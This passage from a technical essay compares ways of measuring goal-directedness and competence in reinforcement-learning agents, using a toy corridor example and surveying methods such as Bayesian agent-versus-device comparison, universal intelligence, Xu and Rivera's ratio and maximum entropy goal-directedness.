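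A random mover is a weak comparison, however. Orseau and colleagues used devices with habits. In a simple version, each device has a fixed probability for each of the three moves, whatever cell it is in, and all such sets of probabilities are equally likely in advance. On average, these devices move right four times in a row with probability 1/15, over five times the probability for the random device.

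| Learner | Moves from cell 1 | P(agent), random device as rival | P(agent), devices with habits as rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | right, right, right, right | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Seeks the coin | right, stay, stay, stay | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Jammed in cell 1 | stay, stay, stay, stay | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Moves at random (one example) | right, left, stay, right | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Both versions put the two skilful learners above one half and the other two below it. The jammed learner falls below partly by luck. In cell 1, pushing against the wall would serve the goal as well as staying, so an agent with that goal would stay less than half the time. If the learner jams in cell 3 instead, only staying serves the goal, and its probability of being an agent rises to 0.91 against the random device and 0.66 against the devices with habits. The random learner can also pass by chance, since it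 takes a flawless path to cell 2, 3, 4 or 5 in 4 episodes out of 81.

These accidents disappear when each learner starts once in every cell, as in the previous section, and one goal must fit all five episodes. The jammed learner's probability of being an agent then drops to almost zero against either rival, and the coin-seeker's rises above 0.999.

The learner that always goes right gets 0.99999 against the random device but only 0.005 against the devices with habits. Half of its 20 moves are now pushes against the end wall. The goal "be in cell 5" doesn't determine whether the learner pushes or stands still there, while a habit of going right predicts the pushes. The same learner earned all 14 possible points for cell 5 from the same five starts. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but the habit describes it better than the goal does.

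### When goal-directedness can stand in for competence

The method measures goal-directedness, meaning how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal. The result depends on the rival descriptions as well as on the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point that we have to choose. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their result a subjective probability. The dependence is awkward in a measure of competence, because whether a learner can reliably get to cell 5 shouldn't depend on whether we have thought of a simple rule that describes how it does so.

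A less skilful path can also score higher for goal-directedness. In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet its odds of being an agent's path were about a hundred times those of the direct route to the magenta balloon. The balloons are in different places, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Length may explain the result, because a long path provides more evidence than a short one, and a clumsy agent can accumulate a lot of evidence if its mistakes still leave its destination obvious.

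Averaging over all error rates creates another problem, because it includes agents that nearly always choose a wrong move. For the learner that always goes right, the averaged formula gives "be in cell 1" and "be in cell 4" the same probability, 0.025, although every move takes the learner away from cell 1 and three of the four take it towards cell 4. This happens because consistently avoiding a cell also makes behaviour predictable. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept the same consequence for their measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where a policy that does as badly as possible at a goal can count as fully directed at it. For competence we would want to exclude such cases, for instance by allowing only error rates below that of random movement, which is 2/3 when one move out of three is best.

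In their slides, Langosco and colleagues list "the policy is capable" and "the policy is goal-directed" as separate items in the description of goal misgeneralisation, but the formal definition tests only whether the policy is goal-directed.

The substitution can still be reasonable, especially when the candidate goals are hard to reach by accident or habit, because behaviour that closely fits such a goal is unlikely without skill. Taking a shortest path through a maze to a distant square meets this condition, but standing still does not. The observer should also use several starting points and include devices that represent the breakdowns that worry them, such as jamming or repeating one move. Under these conditions, a high score is good evidence of competence, but a low score is much weaker evidence of incompetence because a reflex can be very effective.

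It also helps to return to the original two steps and report skill separately. If the learner that always goes right is an agent, the first calculation puts about 94% of the weight on "be in cell 5" and 5% on "be in cell 4". The learner earns all of the available reward for cell 5 and half of it for cell 4, so its average share, weighted by the probability of each goal, is about 97%. The jammed learner would also score nearly 100%, so the share means little unless the learner has first passed the comparison with devices. For the roundabout route to the blue balloon, the comparison is decisive and the skill is moderate, at 36 necessary steps out of 66. Both figures depend on having roughly the right goal space and the right model of how agents pursue goals, and Filan's main objection to the method is that an observer may have neither.

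## When the assumed goals or the assumed kind of agent are wrong

Filan's objection has two parts, one about the goals and one about the planner. Neither problem arose in the test by Langosco and colleagues, because they constructed the paths themselves, but an observer of a trained network has to guess both.

### A goal missing from the list

In the corridor, the learner that always goes right had a 0.92 probability of being an agent rather than a device that moves at random. Nearly all of the support came from the goal "be in cell 5". If the observer had not considered cell 5 as a goal and had divided the weight equally among the other four cells, the best explanation would be "be in cell 4", which makes the last move a mistake. The path would then be slightly less likely for an agent than for the random device, and the probability of being an agent would fall to 0.44.

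The separate figure for skill also falls. The learner walks flawlessly to cell 5, but about 94% of the weight is now on "be in cell 4", for which it earns half of the available reward. Its average share therefore drops from 97% to 49%.

The list of devices matters just as much. If we put cell 5 back but give half of the device weight to "always press right", with the same 10% error rate as the agents, the probability of being an agent is 0.29.

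| Observer's assumptions | P(path given agent) | P(path given device) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cell goals; random device | 0.139 | 0.012 | 0.92 |
| Cell 5 missing; random device | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.44 |
| Five cell goals; half of the device weight on "always press right" | 0.139 | 0.334 | 0.29 |
| Five cell goals plus 95 that never fit; random device | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.36 |

The learner makes the same four moves in every row.

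More evidence does not make up for a goal missing from the list. When the learner starts once in each cell and the list includes cell 5, the probability that it is an agent rather than the random device is 0.99999. Without cell 5, the probability is about 3 in 10 billion, because every push against the end wall counts as a mistake if the goal is any other cell. Filan warned that a wrong assumption can rule out the right answer in this way.

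Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates instead of fixing one, so their model of an agent tolerates more mistakes. For the five starts without cell 5, averaging raises the probability that the learner is an agent back to 0.99, which is the right verdict. But about 95% of the weight then falls on the goal "be in cell 1", nearly the opposite of the true goal, as if the learner wanted to be there and got every move wrong.

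The obvious precaution is to list more goals. The last row of the table shows the effect of adding 95 useless ones: each real goal has only a hundredth of the weight, and four moves provide too little evidence to make up for that. Observing the learner from the five starts provides enough, and brings the probability back to 0.9998. More observation therefore reduces the error from a list that is too long but increases the error from one that is too short, which is a good reason to include more goals. But a very long list will include "stay where you started", and the jammed learner will then get a perfect score.

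A long list of candidate goals can also leave out the right type of goal. The list that Langosco and colleagues used in their grid contained only squares, so it could not include a direction such as "move right", which is how they describe the CoinRun agent's goal.

### Goals that change on the way

A learner might change goals partway through. Orseau and colleagues tested this with a path that heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The whole path is a very inefficient way to reach either balloon.

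The negative logarithm of the path's probability, where a smaller number again means a better prediction, was 64.5 when the system was described as a device, 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that may switch goals. The odds are about a trillion to one that the system is a device if we allow only fixed goals, but about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent if we allow switching.

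The switching model does not make every path look purposeful, because it penalises each switch. At step *t*, it gives a switch a probability of 1/(*t* + 1). Switching at step 20 to one of four balloons adds about 4.4 to the negative logarithm, much less than the 61.8 by which switching reduces it on this path. A system that seemed to change its goal at every step would incur a penalty each time and soon look like a device. For an agent that never switches, the model adds at most the logarithm of *t* + 1, or about 4.6 after 100 steps.

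Allowing for switches is therefore a precaution with little downside on long paths, but it doesn't help if the list omits the balloon the system is heading for.

### The wrong kind of agent

Suppose the list of goals is right but the assumed planner is wrong. A learner in the corridor is heading for cell 5 but rests after every step, so its four moves are right, stay, right, stay, and it ends in cell 3. In the model we have been using, an agent keeps stepping until it arrives, so both rests count as mistakes if the goal is cell 5. The best-fitting goal is cell 3, with one mistake, and the probability that the learner is an agent is 0.41. An observer who knew that such agents rest on every second move would get 0.97, but could not tell from four moves whether the learner was heading for cell 3, 4 or 5.

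*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the general form of this problem. One planner produces the observed behaviour, but the observer assumes a different planner and infers a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under that assumption. By one of the paper's standards, the mistake is harmless if the inferred reward function is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

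Some mistakes are harmless in this sense. One popular planner chooses an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choices are. An observer who knows the policy exactly can assume the wrong temperature and still get the ranking right. A verdict about competence is more sensitive to such mistakes. In the corridor, raising the assumed error rate from 10% to 40% leaves cell 5 as the best-supported goal for the learner that always goes right, but lowers the probability that this learner is an agent from 0.92 to 0.76.

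The inference can also fail if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the environment or about the discount rate, the weight an agent gives to reward one step later. In their later work, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. They find that, however small either mistake is, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward function will be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

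A tiny mistake can have such a large effect because some changes to a reward function leave behaviour as it was. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), and add

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the agent's discount rate. Along any path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so the agent has no reason to act differently. If the observer assumes a slightly different rate γ′, the terms no longer cancel exactly and (γ − γ′)Φ(*s′*) is left over at each step. Since Φ can be as large as we like, the remainder can swamp the original reward.

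These are worst-case results, which show what an observer can't guarantee when almost any reward function is allowed. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of these results, provided the set includes the true one. This puts Filan's two objections in tension, because a short list of goals protects the observer from small mistakes about the planner but makes it more likely that the true goal is missing.

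### Planners that fail

An observer can model how an agent's planning goes wrong, instead of assuming that the agent plans perfectly and then slips at random. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent searches for a plan by examining states, up to a limit drawn at random each time it plans. If the search has not reached the goal by then, the agent follows a partial plan towards a promising state and plans again from there. The search is noisy, but favours states with a low sum of cost so far and estimated distance to the goal.

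The observer keeps many hypotheses at once, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it or met something unexpected. So, unlike the method of Orseau and colleagues, it never has to calculate the best way to reach every goal from every state.

In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It should collect two more keys before opening any door, but it uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the gem, and can then never reach the gem. Their method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Earlier methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot do this after an irreversible mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method inferred goals more accurately than a standard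 Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, from both failed and good plans.

This is a better model of an agent, but it weakens the link between agency and competence. The agent that wasted its key would rightly count as an agent, even though it failed. The more kinds of failure the planner can explain, the weaker a high probability of being an agent is as evidence of skill. The observer then has to estimate skill from the fitted planner. Zhi-Xuan has pointed out that the model has separate settings for how well an agent searches and how long it searches, which roughly correspond to competence and effort. An agent can search well but stop early, or search badly but long enough to find the answer. Those settings could in principle give a measure of competence that doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeded, although the observer still has to supply the possible goals and an accurate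 model of the environment.

### Comparing the learner with partly trained policies

In *Focus*, Shimi (2020) also argues for separating goal-directedness from competence. AlphaGo would consistently lose at Go to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo had stopped trying to win. Shimi proposes a measure called focus, which is meant to capture how hard a system is trying to reach a goal, however badly it does.

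To calculate focus, an observer defines a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere, and collects all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with that reward, including half-trained ones. Focus is high if the learner's policy is close to at least one of these, for instance if the two choose the same action in most states. The observer no longer has to write down a planner, because the training algorithm provides examples of how agents with that goal behave at different levels of skill.

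The difficulty is deciding how much training to require. Shimi noted that if zero training is enough, every policy qualifies, since training could have started from it. If training in the corridor starts with a policy that stays put everywhere, the first policy in the collection is the jammed learner itself, so it gets full focus for every cell. Shimi tentatively suggested requiring training to update the value of every state at least once. A commenter replied that this would be far too strict for Go, because a system that had visited every position would already be extremely capable. Shimi later agreed that the condition was unconvincing and had no replacement for it.

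Focus also fails to single out a goal. Every policy is optimal for the goal "be in any state at all", so every policy has maximum focus towards it. Shimi would give less weight to such trivial goals. Another commenter describes a long chain of states in which an agent can step forward or go back to the start. If one agent learns to reach a certain state and another learns to reach the next one, their policies hardly differ, and each is almost fully focused on the other's goal.

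We could also use the same collection to measure competence, by finding the policy that most resembles the learner's and checking how much training it had. The learner is skilful if its closest match is a fully trained policy for some goal, but not if it only resembles early attempts. This is close to William_S's proposal to count training steps, and it also depends on the training algorithm. It requires a separate training run for every goal on the list.

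### Tests that separate candidate goals

An observer can look for situations that rule out some of the goals on the list instead of perfecting the list in advance. Amin and Singh prove the general case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the experimenter can choose where each action leads, a small number of environments is enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. No experiment can determine the scale of the agent's reward or whether that reward is constant.

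Under their approach, suppose the jammed learner's rewards depend only on the cell, and "stay" is the best action in every cell. Cell 1 must then be worth at least as much as cell 2, or the learner should move, and cell 2 must be worth at least as much as cell 1. The same holds for every neighbouring pair, so all five cells have equal value and only a constant reward is possible. For the learner that always goes right, "be in cell 5" remains a possible goal.

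That apparent test of competence assumes that the agent is exactly optimal. If a learner goes right 99 times in 100 and otherwise stays put, this assumption makes both actions optimal in every cell. They must then be equally good, so again only the constant reward fits the behaviour. Any trained network that sometimes acts at random could fail in the same way, so a practical version has to tolerate some mistakes, and the observer must again assume an error rate.

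Simpler experiments can still decide between two particular goals. In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall fitted "move right" better than "reach the end wall", but its internals would have suggested the opposite. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going. An observer who had used the critic to list possible goals would therefore have left out "move right", the goal that best fits the behaviour.

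In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem. Once they had excluded mazes where the line was in the way, it did so in 89% of 102 cases. The agent was evidently following colour more than shape, although its reward in training had given it no reason to prefer either.

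A success rate is often a poor way to tell which goal an agent has. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking coins. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's goal was clearer from a single scene, in which it jumped again and again against the right-hand wall while a coin lay in plain view behind it.

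They also had an algorithm propose the candidate goals. It compared images from rewarded and unrewarded situations in training with new images from 50 test levels, and produced two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. With the coin reward selected and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is a promising way to find goals that an observer might not think of, but the evidence comes from one game, and the algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so outsiders cannot easily check how it works.

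### Searching for revealing situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define precisely when a level distinguishes an intended goal from a proxy, a wrong goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A level distinguishes the two if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. It does not if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In the corridor, a level distinguishes "go to the coin" from "be in cell 5" unless the coin is in cell 5.

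Their adversary can find levels that expose a wrong goal without knowing the proxy, because those levels tend to have large regret. In the mazes with cheese, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, whereas 2% was enough to make such a difference in CoinRun. All the adversarial methods succeeded when only 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The best method succeeded in every environment with as few as one such level in 100,000, but it used a program that calculated the best achievable reward exactly.

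Without that help, the adversary has to estimate regret, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In practice, it compares the current policy's result with the best result so far in training on the same level. In the keys-and-chests game, levels with few chests reveal misgeneralisation, but an agent seldom does well on them by chance. The best result is therefore low, the estimated regret is small, and the adversary doesn't choose the levels it should. One adversarial method did worse in this game than ordinary training.

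An observer could use the same kind of search to test a finished learner, but a large regret does not show which kind of failure the search has found. In the corridor, with every episode starting in cell 1, the learner that always goes right does worst when the coin is in cell 1, and the jammed learner does worst when the coin is in cell 2. Each earns 0 out of 4 in its worst case. Moving the coin to other cells does not help to explain these failures, because neither learner responds to the coin. The observer can tell the two learners apart by varying the start, as before.

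## Scoring a learner against many goals at once

Averaging a learner's scores over every possible goal does not work as a measure of competence when the learner has a single policy, and the corridor shows why. An observer who does not know the learner's goal might use the average to avoid choosing one, since a learner that is good at many things would score well whatever its goal.

### Why equal weights give every policy the same score

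After each move, the learner is in exactly one cell, so the move earns 1 point for one of the five cell goals and nothing for the other four. Over four moves, every policy earns 4 points in total, an average of 0.8 per goal, so the skilful learners score the same as the broken ones.

Policies still tie on average when the goals are richer. Suppose we draw each cell's reward at random from the same distribution, with mean *m*. Each move then earns *m* on average, wherever it ends, so every policy averages 4*m* over its four moves.

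Counting some goals more heavily than others does produce a ranking, but then the weights decide who wins.

| Learner | Equal weights | Cell 1 counts double | Cell 5 counts double | Share of the maximum for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Jammed in cell 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Moves at random | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Seeks the coin | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

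The last column divides the points for each goal by the most that any policy could earn from cell 1. This makes a point in cell 5 worth four times as much as a point in cell 1 or 2, so it favours learners that travel far. The learner that goes straight to the coin and stays there scores slightly lower than the one that moves at random.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known measure of this kind avoids the tie by letting the agent find out what each environment rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They include every environment that a computer program can describe. Each one sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards can never add up to more than 1. The score of a policy π is

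Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter considered agents with a built-in goal, but objected that each agent would then have only one. They wanted a way to tell the agent its goal, and a reward signal makes this possible without requiring the agent to understand language.

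Suppose a learner in the corridor accepts any of the five cell goals and goes straight to the cell we name. It earns 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the five goals, an average of 2.8. This average exceeds the limit of 0.8 because the learner follows a different policy for each goal. A weaker learner that accepts goals but rests after every step earns 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 2. So averaging over goals separates weak learners from strong ones, provided they accept the goals we give them.

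A learner with a fixed goal of its own can get a low score for universal intelligence even if it is competent, because the measure does not distinguish a lack of skill from pursuing a goal other than the reward. The agent that followed the anti-expert would score low for this reason, just as it got a low reward at test.

The weights are a problem even for agents that do respond to reward. They depend on the length of the shortest program, which in turn depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". In sequence prediction, the choice of language matters little because it changes the limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that it can greatly affect an agent's universal intelligence score.

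Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that heavily favours one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. By choosing such weights, we can make any policy a computer can carry out score as close to the maximum as we like. We can also make AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the weights used to define it, score as close to the minimum as we like. A suitable language could therefore put the jammed learner near the top. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

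Leike and Hutter also construct a language in which every program begins with a string that scrambles the meaning of the agent's actions. Averaged over all the strings, every action has the same effect, so all policies are again equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. They acknowledge that this language is unnatural, because even its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime.

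*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only natural languages, meaning those whose programs translate briefly to and from some standard language, but points out that somebody still has to choose the standard. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the preference for simplicity itself, because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason to give simpler environments more weight.

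Universal intelligence is also hard to calculate. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test difficult to build.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, take from Legg and Hutter the idea of success across a range of situations, but score each agent on its own goal. They study games in which software agents act for human principals. An agent's capability is the fraction of the attainable range that it achieves:

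(what it gets − the least it could get) / (the most it could get − the least it could get),

taking the other players' behaviour as given. This separates weak from strong very clearly. Suppose a fumbling learner wants to be in cell 5, but goes right with probability only 0.6 and otherwise goes left or stays, with probability 0.2 each. Starting in cell 1, it arrives in 13% of episodes, so its capability is 0.13. The learner that always goes right has a capability of 1.

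But using the formula requires knowing the agent's goal. Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate capability from samples of play in which they could see everyone's payoffs, and found capability much harder to infer than alignment. If an agent always plays at the same level, an observer may never see the better outcomes it missed.

### How many goals a policy is nearly optimal for

Xu and Rivera avoid the tie by changing what they count. Instead of adding up rewards, they consider how often a policy turns out to be optimal, or nearly optimal, when they choose the reward function at random. Their measure is a ratio:

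G(π) = P(drawing π by solving for a random reward) / P(drawing π by choosing actions at random).

The numerator is the probability of getting π by drawing a reward function and finding a policy that is optimal for it. The denominator is the probability of getting π by choosing an action at random for every state. A ratio well above 1 suggests that π is the kind of policy that results from pursuing a goal.

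We can calculate the ratio exactly in the corridor. A policy is a choice of left, stay or right for each of the five cells, so there are 3⁵ = 243 policies, and a blind draw produces each with probability 1/243. If each cell has a random reward and the learner cares about the long run, the best policy is to go straight to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. Each cell has the highest reward with probability 1/5.

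| Policy | Chance of drawing it for a random reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks cell 2 from everywhere | 1/5 | 48.6 |
| Goes right in every cell | 1/10 | 24.3 |
| Stays in every cell | 0 | 0 |

The right-going learner gets half the coin-seeker's ratio because pushing against the wall in cell 5 is no better than standing still there, so half of the draws that favour cell 5 produce the policy that goes right but stands still in cell 5. The jammed learner gets zero because, as before, only a constant reward makes staying everywhere optimal. Of the 243 policies, 236 get zero. This is a good result for a measure that does not use the intended goal or need to choose another.

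However, it does not separate a weak learner from a broken one. Take a learner that moves right in every cell except cell 2, where it turns back. It reaches cell 5 from cells 3 and 4 but never from cells 1 and 2. No random reward makes this policy optimal, so it scores zero, like the jammed learner. Xu and Rivera recognise that real agents are never exactly optimal, and propose choosing a tolerance at random and accepting any policy whose reward is within that tolerance of the optimum. The weak learner then gets some credit, but so does the jammed one, because staying put is nearly optimal whenever the cells have nearly equal rewards.

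Larger environments have too many reward functions to check one by one. Xu and Rivera therefore generate many policies with each method and train a classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. If the classifier learns the right probability *p* that the policy came from a random reward, the ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). For the right-going learner, *p* would be 0.96.

They also use a version with sparse rewards, where only a few states or transitions carry any reward. They treat this as a simple kind of goal and expect it to produce policies that look further ahead.

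The first experiment used about 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, including one that always let the agent stay where it was. Half of the environments were solved to produce policies, and the other half were given policies with random actions. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy stayed in one state indefinitely. Policies that did were less likely to come from a reward, and policies that passed through states with many exits were more likely to. A neural network did not do significantly better than a simple logistic regression.

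The method worked less well in less orderly environments. When moves had random outcomes, 10,000 random rewards produced almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one appeared at most three times. If almost every policy is optimal for some reward but none is optimal for many, there is little difference between policies for the ratio to measure.

Xu and Rivera then tried Taxi, a standard test problem with 500 states in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. They trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. To test whether the classifiers had detected goal-directedness, they took policies that had learned the real taxi task and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings hardly changed. They then swapped the actions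 in pairs, so that the taxi did something different in every state but stood still in the same states as before. The ratings did not change either.

A measure of competence should have fallen sharply in both tests. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stayed in place. The classifiers that compare sparse with dense rewards gave taxi policies about the same rating however long they had trained, beyond a trivial amount. Xu and Rivera see this as an advantage, because briefly trained policies would be enough to build a classifier. But it is a serious defect for an observer who wants to tell a novice from an expert.

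They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, giving it feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), on only ten tokens, or on only one. A classifier that read the model's internal activity could put these three cases in the right order, even on a second set of problems. That result concerns the kind of feedback the model received, not how well it solved the problems. The corridor calculation supports the idea behind the ratio, but the experiments do not show that the classifiers can estimate the ratio.

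### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which also covers many goals but uses only the one that best predicts the learner's behaviour. Entropy here means the unpredictability of a policy's actions.

Start with a single known goal, which they express as a utility function *U*. For every average amount of utility that a policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, they find the most random policy that achieves exactly that amount. This gives a range of model agents with every level of success at the goal and no other regularities. In an environment where the agent can see its current state, each model agent chooses action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to

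exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action, allowing for the agent's own randomness later on. The number β represents rationality. At zero the agent moves at random, at infinity it is optimal, and below zero it avoids the goal.

MEG is the improvement in prediction that the best of these model agents offers over pure chance:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over β of the expected sum, over all decisions, of [log P(action | β, *U*) − log(1/A)],

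where A is the number of available actions and the expectation is over what the learner actually does. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, and it predicts the mouse's choice 0.28 bits better than a coin toss. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

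MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative, and that it is zero for a learner that acts at random and for any goal that the learner's actions cannot affect. Multiplying the utility by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the score, whereas in a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, doubling the utility would change how well the goal seemed to fit. Because a policy that is uniquely bad at a goal also gets the maximum score, they suggest an optional minus sign for learners that do worse than chance.

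If the goal is unknown, the observer specifies a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend only on the learner's position, and MEG is the highest score any of them gets. The observer may not have to think of the final goal, because if the learner can affect that goal only through some intermediate variable, its score for the intermediate variable is at least as high. For example, MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow.

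The procedure for scoring a known goal starts with a guess at β and works backwards from the last decision to find the policy that β predicts. It raises β if the learner earns more utility than this policy and lowers β if the learner earns less. The quality of prediction has only one peak as β changes, so the procedure finds the best value or, for a perfect learner, approaches the right score as β grows without limit. For unknown goals, a neural network represents the utility function, and the procedure adjusts the network along with β. It may then stop at a lower peak, so the result is only a lower bound on the score.

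### MEG in the corridor

The corridor allows three moves at each of four steps, so no score there can exceed 4 log₂ 3, or about 6.34 bits. The learner that always goes right reaches this limit when it starts in cell 1. For the goal "be in cell 5", each of its four moves is the only optimal one, so an optimal model agent predicts all four with certainty.

The table allows any goal that gives each cell a fixed reward. The last column averages over the five starting cells and requires the same goal for all of them.

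| Learner | Starting in cell 1 (bits) | Starting once in each cell (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 6.34 | 6.34 |
| Always goes right | 6.34 | 4.34 |
| Fumbles to the right | Between 0.28 and 0.86 | Above 0, at most 0.86 |
| Jammed in cell 1 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The fumbling learner is the one that goes right with probability 0.6. The upper limit is 0.86 because the learner acts partly at random, so even a perfect description of its habits would predict its moves only that much better than chance.

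From one starting cell, MEG therefore ranks the fumbling learner below the jammed one, though a measure of competence should do the reverse. The jammed learner is perfectly predictable, and falls short of the limit only because it is next to a wall. Jammed in cell 3, it would have scored 6.34. A learner that heads for cell 5 but rests after every step scores 3.58, far more than the fumbling one. So regular weaknesses lower the score less than irregular ones.

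Varying the start corrects the ranking. Across the five starts, the jammed learner earns the same number of points for each cell as the random one. The model agent also earns this much when β is zero, because it then moves at random. The rule for adjusting β therefore leaves it at zero, and the score is exactly zero for every goal in the class. The learner that always goes right loses 2 bits on average because it pushes against the end wall, but it stays well ahead of the fumbling learner. In this test, MEG therefore separates a strong learner from a weak but goal-directed one, and both from the broken ones.

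The ranking still depends on the class of goals. If we allow goals about the moves themselves, such as "stay", the jammed learner scores 6.34 from every start. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every policy that does not act at random is fully directed at its own actions. Measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. A missing goal also makes the score too low, as it did in the comparison of agents with devices. But MEG does not spread weight over the candidate goals as that comparison did, so adding goals can never lower a score.

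### What the experiments with MEG found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it one square closer to the cliff. The goal square gives 10 points, a cliff square takes away 10, and every other square takes away 1.

In one experiment, the agents made some proportion of their moves at random and otherwise chose the best move. In the other, all the agents were optimal, but the size of the goal varied from one to four squares. MacDermott and colleagues used natural logarithms, and the table gives their results converted to bits.

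| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of one square | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| Optimal, goal of two squares | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| Optimal, goal of three squares | 24.2 | 48.5 |
| Optimal, goal of four squares | 27.3 | 51.1 |
| 10% random moves | 3.5 | 37.7 |
| 30% random moves | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| 50% random moves | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 70% random moves | Under 0.01 | 0.1 |

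More random policies get lower scores, as they should, though neither column gives skill as a percentage. With the true reward, even 10% random moves reduce the score from 54.5 to 3.5, probably because a few slips near the cliff lose so much reward that the best-fitting model agent has to be far clumsier than the real one. When the search includes other rewards, the same policy keeps about three quarters of the optimal policy's score.

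The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. All four optimal policies are equally good at their goals, but the score for the true reward roughly halves when the goal grows from one square to three. More policies do well at an easy goal, so success at it is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. The score for the best reward stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the search can find a narrower goal that covers only those. In the first row, the search found a reward that scored lower than the true one, so it can miss a better explanation.

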